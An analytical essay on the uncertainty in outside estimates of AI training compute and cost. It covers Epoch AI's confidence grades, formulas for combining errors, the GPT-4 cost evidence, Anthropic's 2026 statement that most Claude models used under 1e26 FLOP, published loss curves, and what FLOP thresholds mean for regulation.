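An analyst who estimates a model's training compute from a leak, a remark, a test score or a price must also decide how much to trust the estimate. Epoch AI gives most models in its database one of three confidence grades. Each grade stands for a 90% range, so if the grades are accurate, the true value falls within the range nine times out of ten.

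| Grade | 90% range | Range for an estimate of 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3e24 to 3e25 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 1e24 to 1e26 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of about 31 | 3e23 to 3e26 |

The factor applies in both directions, so the top of a Likely range is 100 times the bottom. Epoch AI has defined the grades as 90% ranges since June 2024. Most errors should be much smaller than the limit. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, half of all Likely estimates are within a factor of 2.6 of the truth, and half of all Speculative estimates are within a factor of 4.1.

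### What a grade covers

Epoch AI gives each model a single grade for three numbers: training compute, parameters and training dataset size. The grade is for the most uncertain of the three, which is usually compute, partly because analysts often calculate compute by multiplying the other two, which combines their errors. If the parameter count and the token count are each within a factor of 3, and the two errors are unrelated, the compute is only within a factor of 4.7.

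The rule ignores blank entries, so a grade may have nothing to do with compute. In Epoch AI's database, 3,535 of the 3,731 models have a grade but only 1,429 have a compute figure. At least 59% of the grades therefore describe a parameter count or a dataset size. A model whose developer reports the exact compute can also get a poor grade because someone had to guess its dataset size. The grade doesn't cover the training costs that the database gives for 225 models.

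Epoch AI grades a number Confident if the developer reported it or if Epoch can calculate it without assumptions. If only the utilization is missing, the estimate usually stays Confident, because assuming 39% introduces an error of at most a factor of 1.3 when the true utilization is in the usual range.

Epoch AI gives MedBERT as an example of an estimate that drops to Likely. The number format is missing, and it is unclear whether the developers used the chip's tensor cores (circuits for fast matrix arithmetic). Together, these unknowns could change the estimated compute by a factor of four, more than the Confident grade allows.

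GPT-4 is the example of a Speculative estimate, because Epoch AI had only secondhand reports from which to estimate the hardware and training duration. Its estimate is 2.1e25 FLOP, and a factor of 31 either way gives a range of 7e23 to 6.5e26. The low end is about a fifth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and the high end is above Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, that range implies a 36% chance that GPT-4 took less than 1e25 FLOP. Yet Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) calls GPT-4 the first model trained at that scale, so the group seems more confident in the estimate than the grade implies.

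Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces a newer description of the grades, which would put GPT-4 in a different one. Confident estimates rest on high-quality sources, such as a technical paper reporting that a model trained on 30,000 H100s for 45 days, which would be 3.5e25 to 5.8e25 FLOP at the usual utilization. The Likely grade covers the same kind of calculation with less reliable inputs, including "a detailed leak" or an engineer's remarks on a podcast. Speculative estimates are best guesses, for example from the compute of models with similar capabilities. Under this description, GPT-4 looks like a Likely estimate, with a range of 2.1e24 to 2.1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP uses different labels and marks GPT-4 "Low-precision", which seems to be the middle one of three.

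The list also includes some ranges, which are more useful than the labels. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 has the label Speculative, but its entry gives a probable range of 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP for training. Applying a factor of 31 to the central estimate of 1.5e26 would give a wider range, from 5e24 to 5e27.

No grade covers disagreement about what to count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives the example of a developer that uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one. It isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one, so two analysts could publish different totals even if they knew every number exactly.

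### From a grade to a range in dollars

The cost of a run is its compute multiplied by a price, so the errors multiply too. If the compute could be off by a factor of 10 and the price by a factor of 2, the worst case is a factor of 20. But both errors are unlikely to reach their limits in the same direction. If they are independent, meaning that the size of one has no bearing on the size of the other, the combined 90% factor is:

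combined factor = 10^√((log10 a)² + (log10 b)²)

Here a and b are the two separate factors. For 10 and 2, the logarithms are 1 and 0.30, their squares add up to 1.09, and the square root is 1.04. Raising 10 to that power gives about 11. The table applies this to the illustrative run of 1e26 FLOP, which costs $140 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, with a price that could be off by a factor of 2:

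| Grade of the compute estimate | Combined factor | 90% range for the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3.7 | $38 million to $510 million |
| Likely | 11 | $13 million to $1.5 billion |
| Speculative | 33 | $4 million to $4.6 billion |

The larger error accounts for most of the combined error. Learning the exact price would reduce the uncertainty in a Likely cost estimate only from a factor of 11 to a factor of 10, so an analyst with such an estimate should look for better evidence on compute first. For a Confident estimate, knowing the price would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 3.7 to a factor of 3.

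Further inputs enter the formula in the same way. To include all the compute used in development, not just the final run, Cottier and colleagues multiply by a factor with a 90% range of 1.2 to 4. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2.2, with an error of a factor of about 1.8 either way. For a Confident estimate of the same run, this raises the central cost from $140 million to about $307 million and the combined error factor from 3.7 to 4.2.

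The formula exaggerates the error when the compute estimate was derived from a cost. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and from this Epoch AI estimated between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. Converting that range back at $2 an hour and 40% utilization gives $15 million to $140 million, while the original phrase suggests something like $20 million to $60 million. The extra width comes from doubts about price and utilization, which affect the compute estimate but not what Anthropic paid, so the original remark is a better source for the cost. Similarly, when the chip-hours are known, it is better to multiply them by a price directly, because going through FLOP adds an unnecessary assumption about utilization.

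### Simulating the range

*AI Chip Users* (2026), from Epoch AI, uses a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the total computing power available to each leading developer. Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a probability distribution, drew values at random many times, and calculated the result for each draw. The median result is the central estimate, and the published range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

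Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the inputs. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, the last step is short:

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending, yearly rate | $2.73 billion | $3.58 billion | $4.47 billion |
| Price per H100-equivalent hour | $1.51 | $1.95 | $2.52 |
| H100 equivalents | 145,000 | 209,000 | 298,000 |

Dividing the median spending by the median price and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the median number of chips. In the simulation, that number is uncertain by a factor of 1.43 either way. The square-root formula gives the same factor when it combines the uncertainty in spending (a factor of 1.28) with the uncertainty in price (a factor of 1.29). An analyst can therefore skip the simulation when the estimate is a simple product or ratio.

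A simulation is more useful when the uncertainty is lopsided, because a grade that extends equally in both directions can't show this. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that this means the power of the computing equipment alone, and a 10% chance that it includes cooling and other overheads. In the second case, the equipment's power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. The simulation includes both possibilities, along with rounding, the mix of chips and several other unknowns. It gives a median of 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The bottom of the range is a factor of 1.39 below the median and the top is a factor of 1.26 above it, partly because the second case can only lower the result.

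Simulations can also handle related errors. Anthropic's spending figures for 2024 and 2025 both come from the news site The Information, and Epoch AI gave the errors in the two figures a correlation of 0.5. A draw that is too high for one year therefore tends to be too high for the other, as would happen if the reporters had misunderstood what the company counted as cloud spending.

These ranges are much narrower than even the range for the Confident grade, but they describe a company's whole stock of chips, for which there is better evidence than for most individual models. They also depend on the distributions that Epoch AI chose, and the group says "there is also some guesswork involved". For Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025, its main source was a memo for investors in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity. Epoch AI allowed for possible bias by giving the memo's figure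 of 1.4 gigawatts a range of 1.0 to 1.9. The width of that range is a judgment that no calculation can settle, and someone who trusted OpenAI less might have chosen a wider one.

### Two estimates of the same quantity

When two independent estimates describe the same quantity, combining them reduces the error. The usual method is to average their logarithms, giving each a weight of 1 ÷ (log10 of its factor)². The combined factor is:

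combined factor = 10^(1 ÷ √(1 ÷ (log10 a)² + 1 ÷ (log10 b)²))

Suppose a leak implies 1e26 FLOP within a factor of 10, and hardware records imply 3e25 within a factor of 3. The weights are 1 and 4.4, so the combined estimate is 3.8e25, within a factor of 2.7. Adding the leak reduces the error only slightly because it has so little weight. Combining two equally precise estimates would reduce the error more.

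That gain depends on independence. The table shows what happens when an analyst averages two estimates that are each within a factor of 10:

| Relationship between the errors | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5.1 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 7.3 |
| Same source, so the same error | 10 |

Two reports from the same source provide no more evidence than one. For example, an analyst who averaged the leaked figure for GPT-4 with Epoch AI's secondhand estimate, which relies on the same source, would claim a smaller error without having any new evidence.

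Averaging also doesn't correct a bias the analyst already knows about. Benchmark scores imply 6.4e25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, while evidence about the cluster implies 2.6e26. If we treat these estimates as accurate to within factors of 5 and 3 respectively, the formula gives 1.7e26. The cluster estimate alone is better than that average, because nobody had tested the benchmark method on a model that large.

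Epoch AI sometimes chooses one estimate when it could have combined two. For example, it estimated OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 as 1.74 million H100 equivalents based on power capacity and 1.64 million based on cloud spending. Pooling them would have given about 1.70 million and reduced the error only slightly, from a factor of 1.32 to 1.25. Epoch AI kept the power-based figure, because converting a year's spending into capacity on a single date takes more assumptions, and used the spending-based figure as a check. The two models agreed less closely for the end of 2024, when the power model gave 384,000 and the spending model 506,000, though their ranges overlap.

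A lower bound such as "more than $50 million" only rules out smaller values, so it should be used to cut off the low end of an estimate, not averaged with it. For example, if an analyst's estimate is $100 million within a factor of 3, or $33 million to $300 million, removing everything below $50 million and recalculating raises the median to $113 million and gives a range of about $56 million to $316 million. Treating the $50 million as a second estimate and taking the geometric mean of the two would give $71 million, which wrongly lowers the estimate in response to evidence that the cost was above a certain amount.

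Epoch AI has a lower limit of this kind for Anthropic's computing capacity. Two of Amazon's data center campuses probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic also rented other chips. Totals far below that range are implausible, but the limit is no reason to reduce the central estimate of more than a million.

### Can the GPT-4 leak and Altman's remark both be right?

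The leak put GPT-4's final training run at about $63 million, and Sam Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Whether these conflict depends first on the price of an A100-hour. The table uses the original leak's 25,000 chips and the 20,000 in the later revision:

| Price per chip-hour | 54 to 60 million chip-hours (25,000 chips) | 43 to 48 million chip-hours (20,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|
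| $1.00 | $54 to $60 million | $43 to $48 million |
| $1.50 | $81 to $90 million | $65 to $72 million |
| $2.00 | $108 to $120 million | $86 to $96 million |

With the original chip count, the final run alone costs more than $100 million once the price per A100-hour reaches $1.67 to $1.85. With the revised count, it costs less than that even at $2. In January 2023 SemiAnalysis put the usual price at about $1.50, based on surveys of startups and larger companies that rented clusters of 256 chips. It gave $1.36 as the list price on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for customers who committed to three years. OpenAI was a far larger customer and a partner of Microsoft, so it probably didn't pay more than a startup would.

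The other possibility is that Altman was counting more than the final run. If all of development took m times as much compute as the final run, his remark requires that:

price × m > $100 million ÷ chip-hours

For 54 to 60 million chip-hours, m has to be at least 1.67 to 1.85 at $1 an hour, but only 1.11 to 1.23 at $1.50. The remark sets a minimum only for the product of price and scope, so we can't tell from it which of the two was higher than the leak assumed.

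Other evidence favors the wider scope. The midpoint of Cottier and colleagues' range for m is 2.2, which is enough even at $1 an hour and without counting salaries. The price explanation works only if OpenAI paid more than the market rate. Both explanations could be partly true, and a contract price from Microsoft or a clear definition from Altman would settle much of the question.

Until then, his remark shouldn't change the estimate for the final run. Removing every value below $100 million would discard most of the table on the assumption that he meant the final run, which he never specified. If he meant all of development, the limit applies to that total instead. At $1 an hour and with m between 1.2 and 4, computing for development would have cost $65 million to $240 million. Leaving salaries aside, his remark would rule out the part of that range below $100 million.

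### Are the grades any good?

Three grades are too few to separate estimates of very different quality. Epoch AI's database notes on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, include two calculations. One uses 1.72 million A100-hours at 40% utilization and gives 7.7e23 FLOP, and the other counts operations and gives 8.4e23. They differ by 9%, but the model's grade, Confident, allows for a factor of 3. Epoch AI's staff maintain thousands of entries, and they could reasonably argue that a rough label for each is better than none. The notes give the details to a reader who looks up one model, but they help less with a whole dataset, because they are free text and a program can't easily turn them into ranges.

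The grades' symmetry is a more serious problem because much of the evidence about training costs is one-sided. Benchmark scores mostly lead to overestimates when developers' methods have improved, and a phrase like "more than" excludes only low values.

The shape of the range can mislead too. If the leak about GPT-4 is broadly right, then 20,000 to 25,000 chips ran for 90 to 100 days, and the usual utilization gives 1.5e25 to 3.4e25 FLOP, a factor of only 1.5 either way. Most of the uncertainty is about whether to believe the leak. If, for illustration, we give it an 80% chance of being right and otherwise fall back on a guess that could be off by a factor of 31, the 90% range is a factor of about 4 either way, or roughly 5e24 to 9e25 FLOP. Epoch AI used a mixture like this for the two readings of OpenAI's power figure, and it would suit leaked figures better than a fixed grade. The 80% would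 still be a judgment, but other analysts could see and dispute it.

It is also hard to test whether the grades are well calibrated, meaning that nine in ten true values fall inside the ranges. Testing this requires many estimates whose true values later became public, and the most secretive developers rarely release them. Even ten cases with no misses would be weak evidence of good calibration. A perfectly calibrated analyst has a 35% chance of that result, and an overconfident analyst whose ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time still has an 11% chance. The cases that come to light may also be unusual, since companies choose what to disclose.

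Some steps are easier to test. Epoch AI uses a language model to identify the number format in which developers trained their models, and it was wrong 4% of the time on a validation set of 192 models. Like the cross-validation of benchmark imputation, this test checks one step but not the judgment used to choose a grade for a model like GPT-4. Testing that judgment requires comparing estimates with figures that developers released later.

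### What happens to the error ranges when others reuse the estimates?

In April 2026, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) said only that its figures came from the AI literature "albeit with some uncertainty". The December 2026 page is much better because it defines all three grades below the chart and uses color to separate compute figures that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated. But the colors don't show the grades, so an estimate within a factor of 3 looks the same as one within a factor of 31. Readers also can't assume that every "estimated" point is inaccurate, because counting operations from a published design can be very accurate.

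Cost figures lose more detail when they are republished. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024) takes its dollar amounts from Cottier and colleagues but gives no error range or grade for them. It also calls them the "cost of developing the AI system", although they cover only the hardware and energy for the final training run. For GPT-4, that figure is $40 million, while the development cost was well over $100 million, so the wording could mislead a reader as much as the missing range.

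The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), also relies on Epoch AI's data. It plots training compute without grades or ranges and explains in a footnote that Epoch AI estimates figures that developers don't report. One chart compares American and Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, whose compute anyone can calculate from its technical report, and Grok 4, whose estimate rests largely on vague public statements. The report does warn that the comparison for recent years "cannot be fully substantiated" because American developers haven't reported their compute.

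Stanford HAI also gives the emissions from training Grok 4 as a single number, 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is less than half of Epoch AI's 154,000.

There are two good replies to the complaint about lost ranges. First, Epoch AI's graphs mark Speculative models with a small question mark, and its database includes the grades, so anyone who redraws the graphs could include them too. However, the graphs don't mark Likely estimates, which may be off by a factor of 10. Second, the ranges matter little for long-term trends. Training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, so an error of a factor of 10 equals about 19 months of growth on a chart that covers decades. Random errors also tend to cancel out over hundreds of models. Neither reply helps someone comparing two models from the same year.

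An estimate can become the standard for judging other estimates. In January 2022, Tamay (2022) opened a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about how much compute GPT-4's training would take. Metaculus settled it in October 2023 at 2.1e25 FLOP, the same figure as Epoch AI's estimate, with no range attached. The forecasters' combined prediction was 1.3e25 FLOP. The two figures differ by a factor of 1.6, far less than the uncertainty in Metaculus's answer under either grade that might apply to it. The forecasters' prediction may therefore have been closer to the truth than the figure used to score it.

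## How accurate have outside estimates proved?

The strongest recent test of outside estimates came from two co-founders of Anthropic on December 4, 2026. Sam McCandlish wrote on social media that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, had taken less than 1e26 FLOP. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same limit in an essay published that day, and backslashN quotes him as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less".

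McCandlish then clarified that the limit includes post-training. A limit on pre-training alone would have been much less informative, because developers were expanding reinforcement learning quickly. In a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months.

No account of the two statements gives a figure for any single model, and "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 1e26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He expects that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less, but the statement doesn't cover Opus 4.5 because Anthropic released it in November 2025.

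Opus 5.5 is the hardest to classify. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives Opus 5.5's score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as 177.4. Fable 5.1, released a month earlier, scored 174.6. Opus 5.5 therefore advanced the frontier of Anthropic's released models, and it may be one of those McCandlish meant. But the earlier Opus models could also fit his description, so we can't tell from his wording whether he meant Opus 5.5.

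The small models make "most" easier to satisfy. Anthropic post-trained Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 together. If only Fable exceeded the limit, three of the four would still be under it.

### Which estimates does the statement contradict?

| Model | Released | Outside estimate of training compute | Compared with the limit of 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 1.6e25 (Epoch AI) | Not covered, and below it anyway |
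| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 3.6e25 (Epoch AI) | Not covered, and below it anyway |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4e25 (Epoch AI) | Not covered, and below it anyway |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5e26 (Epoch AI) | Not covered, but above it |
| Opus 4.x series | 2025 and 2026 | 3e26 (Nesov) | At least 3 times too high for any 2026 model under the limit |

The statement doesn't contradict any of the four estimates from Epoch AI, because Anthropic released all four models before 2026. Opus 4 could have used more compute than its more capable successors, which took less than 1e26 FLOP, if methods improved quickly enough. If Opus 4 also used less than 1e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's central estimate would be too high by a factor of at least 1.5, but the true figure could still fall within its published range, which starts at 5e25.

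Nesov's estimate was much less accurate. His 3e26 FLOP covered only the initial training of Opus 4.x, but Anthropic's limit also includes reinforcement learning, so the error for a 2026 Opus model under the limit is at least somewhat more than threefold and could be far larger. If a model took 3e25 FLOP, which the phrase "considerably less" allows, his estimate was ten times too high. His revised guess of about a quarter of the original fits the statement better, but he chose it after reading the statement, so the agreement isn't evidence that it is right.

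Because of a single sentence from the developer, Nesov cut his figures for both a past and a future model by a factor of four. He lowered his forecast for the future model, Anthropic's next large one, from 6e27 FLOP to about 1.5e27.

### Why were the guesses too high?

Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms, which he believes have contributed more to recent gains in capability than larger training runs have. Anthropic's own scores suggest that the extra compute may have mattered little. 机器之心 reports a score of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 47 points below Opus 5.5. On Epoch AI's similar public index, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to a gain of about nine points.

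If Opus 5.5 took 1e26 FLOP and Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6e25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is right, the 2.8-fold increase in compute would explain only four of the 47 points. If Opus 5.5 is an exception and took 1e27 FLOP, compute would explain 13.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency improves sixfold a year, which would add about 16 points over the 27 months between the two releases. If Opus 5.5 was at the limit, more than half of the gain remains unexplained. Much of the rest probably came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer, though the conversion from points to compute may also be unreliable over such a large gap.

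Extrapolating from past growth would also have produced an overestimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its median scenario that the largest training run continues to grow 4.6-fold a year. Growth at that rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 would give 7.6e26 FLOP by June 2026, almost eight times Anthropic's limit. The rate describes the largest run across the industry, and a single developer's runs need not grow as fast.

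Anthropic's steeply rising compute spending would have encouraged the same mistake, but a company's total spending is a poor guide to the size of any one run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 1e26 FLOP.

Anthropic may also train models more efficiently than its competitors. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said the company believes it does, but admitted that it can't see their data. If the company is right, estimates for Claude based on other companies' models will tend to be too high. That would be no reason to lower estimates for OpenAI or xAI models, such as Epoch AI's 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4.

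Some of the disagreement could come from what people count. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training compute but not the compute used to generate synthetic data. A US executive order that is no longer in force also excluded it, while the EU AI Act includes it. Generating synthetic data accounted for about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, a Microsoft model that relied on such data unusually heavily. Including a similar share could raise another model's total from 8e25 FLOP to 1e26 or slightly above.

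Distillation raises the same problem, and McCandlish's clarification about post-training doesn't resolve either question. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from the model behind Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8 could be under the limit even though its development depended on a much larger training run.

### The rest of the record

There are very few other cases in which outsiders estimated something about an undisclosed model and the developer later released relevant evidence.

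| Case | Outside estimate | Later or withheld evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus models released in 2026 | 3e26 FLOP | Most 2026 Claude models took less than 1e26 | Probably a miss, by at least a factor of 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6e25 FLOP, or about $51 million | Amodei's "few $10M's" | A hit, but perhaps not a blind one |
| o1 and o3 | Built on GPT-4o | Almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o | Probably a hit, though only about their origin |
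| GPT-4 | About $63 million for the final run | Altman's "more than" $100 million | Undecided |
| Seven hold-out tests on models with known compute | Benchmark imputation | The known values | Five within a factor of 3, all within a factor of 5 |

The Sonnet estimate appears accurate, but "a few" tens of millions of dollars is a wide range. Epoch AI also quotes Amodei's remark in its entry for the model, so its analysts may have known his figure before they settled on their own. The benchmark calculation, however, left them less room to adjust the estimate to match his figure than a judgment about a leak would have.

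The hold-out tests are better evidence of accuracy because the method never used the figures it was estimating. Five of the seven estimates were too high, including the two least accurate, and the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low.

These results would easily fit Epoch AI's Likely grade but not its Confident grade, although seven tests are too few to measure a 10% failure rate precisely. The tests also used models with published weights. Only one estimate could be checked in the one recent test on closed models, Anthropic's statement, and the result was worse.

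No developer of a leading closed model seems to have disclosed its exact total training cost after outsiders published an estimate. Court records and company filings, including Anthropic's S-1, don't appear to contain such a figure either.

Forecasts of how many models will pass a compute threshold by a given date are hard to check when developers don't disclose their compute. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Anyone checking that projection will have to rely largely on outside estimates of compute for the closed models. If those estimates are too high, the count will be too high as well, and the forecast could appear correct when it was wrong.

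### What can a loss curve tell an estimator?

OpenAI's disclosure of November 22, 2026 included no compute figures and no costs. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, along with that of an unreleased model. He was proposing that developers use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. Combined with the scores and compute estimates for four of the models, the losses are still useful:

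| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's estimate of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 3.8e25 FLOP |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Slightly above GPT-4o's |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Slightly above GPT-4o's |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 6.4e25 FLOP from benchmarks, 2.6e26 from the cluster |

In 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. The nearly identical losses are good evidence that o1 was built on GPT-4o, since a new pre-training run would probably have produced a different loss. They don't show how much compute the further training took, because pre-training loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins.

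GPT-4.5's lower loss is consistent with a larger pre-training run. But both of Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 are higher than its estimate for GPT-4o, so the curve doesn't help us choose between the two GPT-4.5 estimates.

The curve is even harder to interpret for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761 and the unreleased model's is 0.732. These losses are part of the faster decline that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the models' capability scores have not accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

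Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's curve, which provides another check on earlier estimates. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279. Epoch AI had estimated 3.6e25 FLOP for 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores and 3.4e25 for 3.7 Sonnet from a remark about cost. The equal losses suggest that Anthropic used similar amounts of pre-training compute for both, and perhaps the same pre-trained model. This supports the ratio between the two estimates, though both could be wrong by the same factor. The 10-point gap between the two models' scores, which would otherwise suggest a roughly 15-fold difference in compute, probably came mainly from reinforcement learning.

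Loss curves can also help analysts avoid counting one training run twice. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 both have a loss of 0.250, so they may share a pre-trained model despite their different names and release dates, though equal losses don't prove this. A model with a slightly lower loss than its predecessor may not have been trained from scratch either. Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic continued training the same model as Fable 5 on more text.

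Losses from different companies can't be compared directly. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Comparing Anthropic's 0.225 for its November internal model with OpenAI's 0.732 for its own therefore doesn't show which company used more compute.

Future curves may be less reliable if regulators or companies start to set limits based on loss. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how they reduce the learning rate near the end of training. Customers pay for the finished model and never see its pretraining loss.

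### Companies choose which facts to release

McCandlish's disclosure supported a change Anthropic had been proposing since June 2026, which was for laws on large developers to use a threshold of 1e25 FLOP instead of 1e26. The disclosure suggests that the higher threshold misses capable models. To make that argument, he only needed to reveal which side of 1e26 most models fell on. A figure for Fable 5.2 would have been more useful to estimators, but competitors would also have learned more from it, and it might have weakened his case if it was above 1e26.

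There are still reasons to believe him. He acknowledged that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively, and IT之家 reports that he expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because more Claude models would come under regulation. A company trying only to reduce its own legal burden is unlikely to have made this argument. The claim is also specific enough to be risky if false, particularly less than six weeks after Anthropic published its S-1. However, he also had a possible motive to understate the figure, since investors like to hear that a company needs less compute than people thought.

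Outsiders may eventually be able to check such claims. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams and have them monitor certain measurements, including how the company allocates its compute. If the evaluators could also see the totals for individual training runs, they could confirm the limit without publishing the numbers.

Developers are most likely to correct outside estimates when the correction helps them, so the record of known errors is selective. Amodei's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Altman's answer about GPT-4 both supported arguments they were making at the time. A company that is content with a wrong estimate of its costs can say nothing, and the error never enters the record. The apparent tendency to overestimate Claude's compute may therefore partly reflect which facts Anthropic wanted known.

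### Which models count as large?

An error of a factor of 2 or 3 matters most when a law sets a threshold in FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 1e26 FLOP to identify frontier models. Developers know their own totals, but lawmakers have to rely on outside estimates when choosing a threshold, and so do officials when deciding how many staff they need.

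*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) took its April 2025 figures from Epoch AI's data and forecast how the totals would grow. The table also includes the projections that Epoch AI published a month later.

| Date | Models above 1e25 FLOP | Models above 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, estimated count | About 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027, Epoch AI's projection | Not given here | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
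| End of 2028, Kumar and Manning's forecast | 165 (90% range 103 to 306) | 81 (90% range 45 to 148) |
| 2030, Epoch AI's projection | Not given here | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

The two groups count slightly different things. Epoch AI includes only notable models and counts a base model and its later versions once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one entry. A regulator who counted every released version would get a higher number.

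Only two models are estimated to be above 1e26 FLOP, so revising one estimate could change the count by half. GPT-4.5 is below that threshold if we estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores, but above it if we use the evidence about its cluster. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4 is above the threshold, but the range extends well below it.

We can also estimate what happens if every figure is wrong in the same direction. Kumar and Manning found that models ten times larger receive about ten times as much of the total training compute. This implies that each tenfold range of model size contains about the same number of models, so for those released in one year:

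number above a threshold ∝ log10(largest run ÷ threshold)

If the largest run in a given year is estimated at 5e26 FLOP and every estimate is double the true value, the true number of models above 1e26 is 43% lower than the estimated number, because log10(5) is 0.70 and log10(2.5) is 0.40. The number above 1e25 is only 18% lower. A systematic error therefore distorts the count much more when the threshold is close to the largest run.

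Anthropic's statement suggests that the projections for 1e26 may be too high, since they assume that leading developers will continue to scale up their runs much as before. It doesn't refute them, because it covers only one company, allows exceptions, and gives no count of the runs above 1e26 that competitors completed.

McCandlish argues for 1e25 because the higher threshold, 1e26, no longer captures the models that matter. As an example, he says an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, fell outside regulation because the rules relied on 1e26 alone. He also expects AI systems to take over more algorithmic research, which could improve models faster without larger training runs. He says Anthropic described 1e26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53.

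Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the central estimate, a capability that once took 1e26 FLOP would take 1e25 after about 15 months. The same decline would take 28 months at the lower estimate of 2.7-fold a year and 9 months at the higher estimate of 20-fold. After that, the new threshold would miss the same capabilities that the old one misses now.

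The lower threshold would also cover more models. In April 2025, it would have covered about fifteen times as many as the higher one. If Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are right, it would cover only about twice as many by the end of 2028, because many new models would exceed both thresholds. Anthropic's proposal applies only to large developers, which should limit the burden on smaller ones.

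A threshold that rises with the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 models a year if the rule covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest. But if a competitor trained a model with 2e27 FLOP, the cutoff would be 2e26, and every Claude model under Anthropic's limit would fall outside the rule, however capable it was.

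Epoch AI makes a reasonable case for keeping some compute threshold. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, and auditors can check the total afterward, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. Epoch AI proposes using compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny, then examining them by other means. McCandlish also wants rules to consider a model's capabilities and how much AI is accelerating research.

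Overestimates could do more harm in an international agreement that relied on monitoring large clusters, a risk that worries backslashN. If a frontier model takes 1e26 FLOP, 10,000 H100s could train it in about ten months at 40% utilization. If it takes 3e26 FLOP, the same cluster would need more than two years. Inspectors who believed the higher figure might decide that a cluster of this size was too small to watch.
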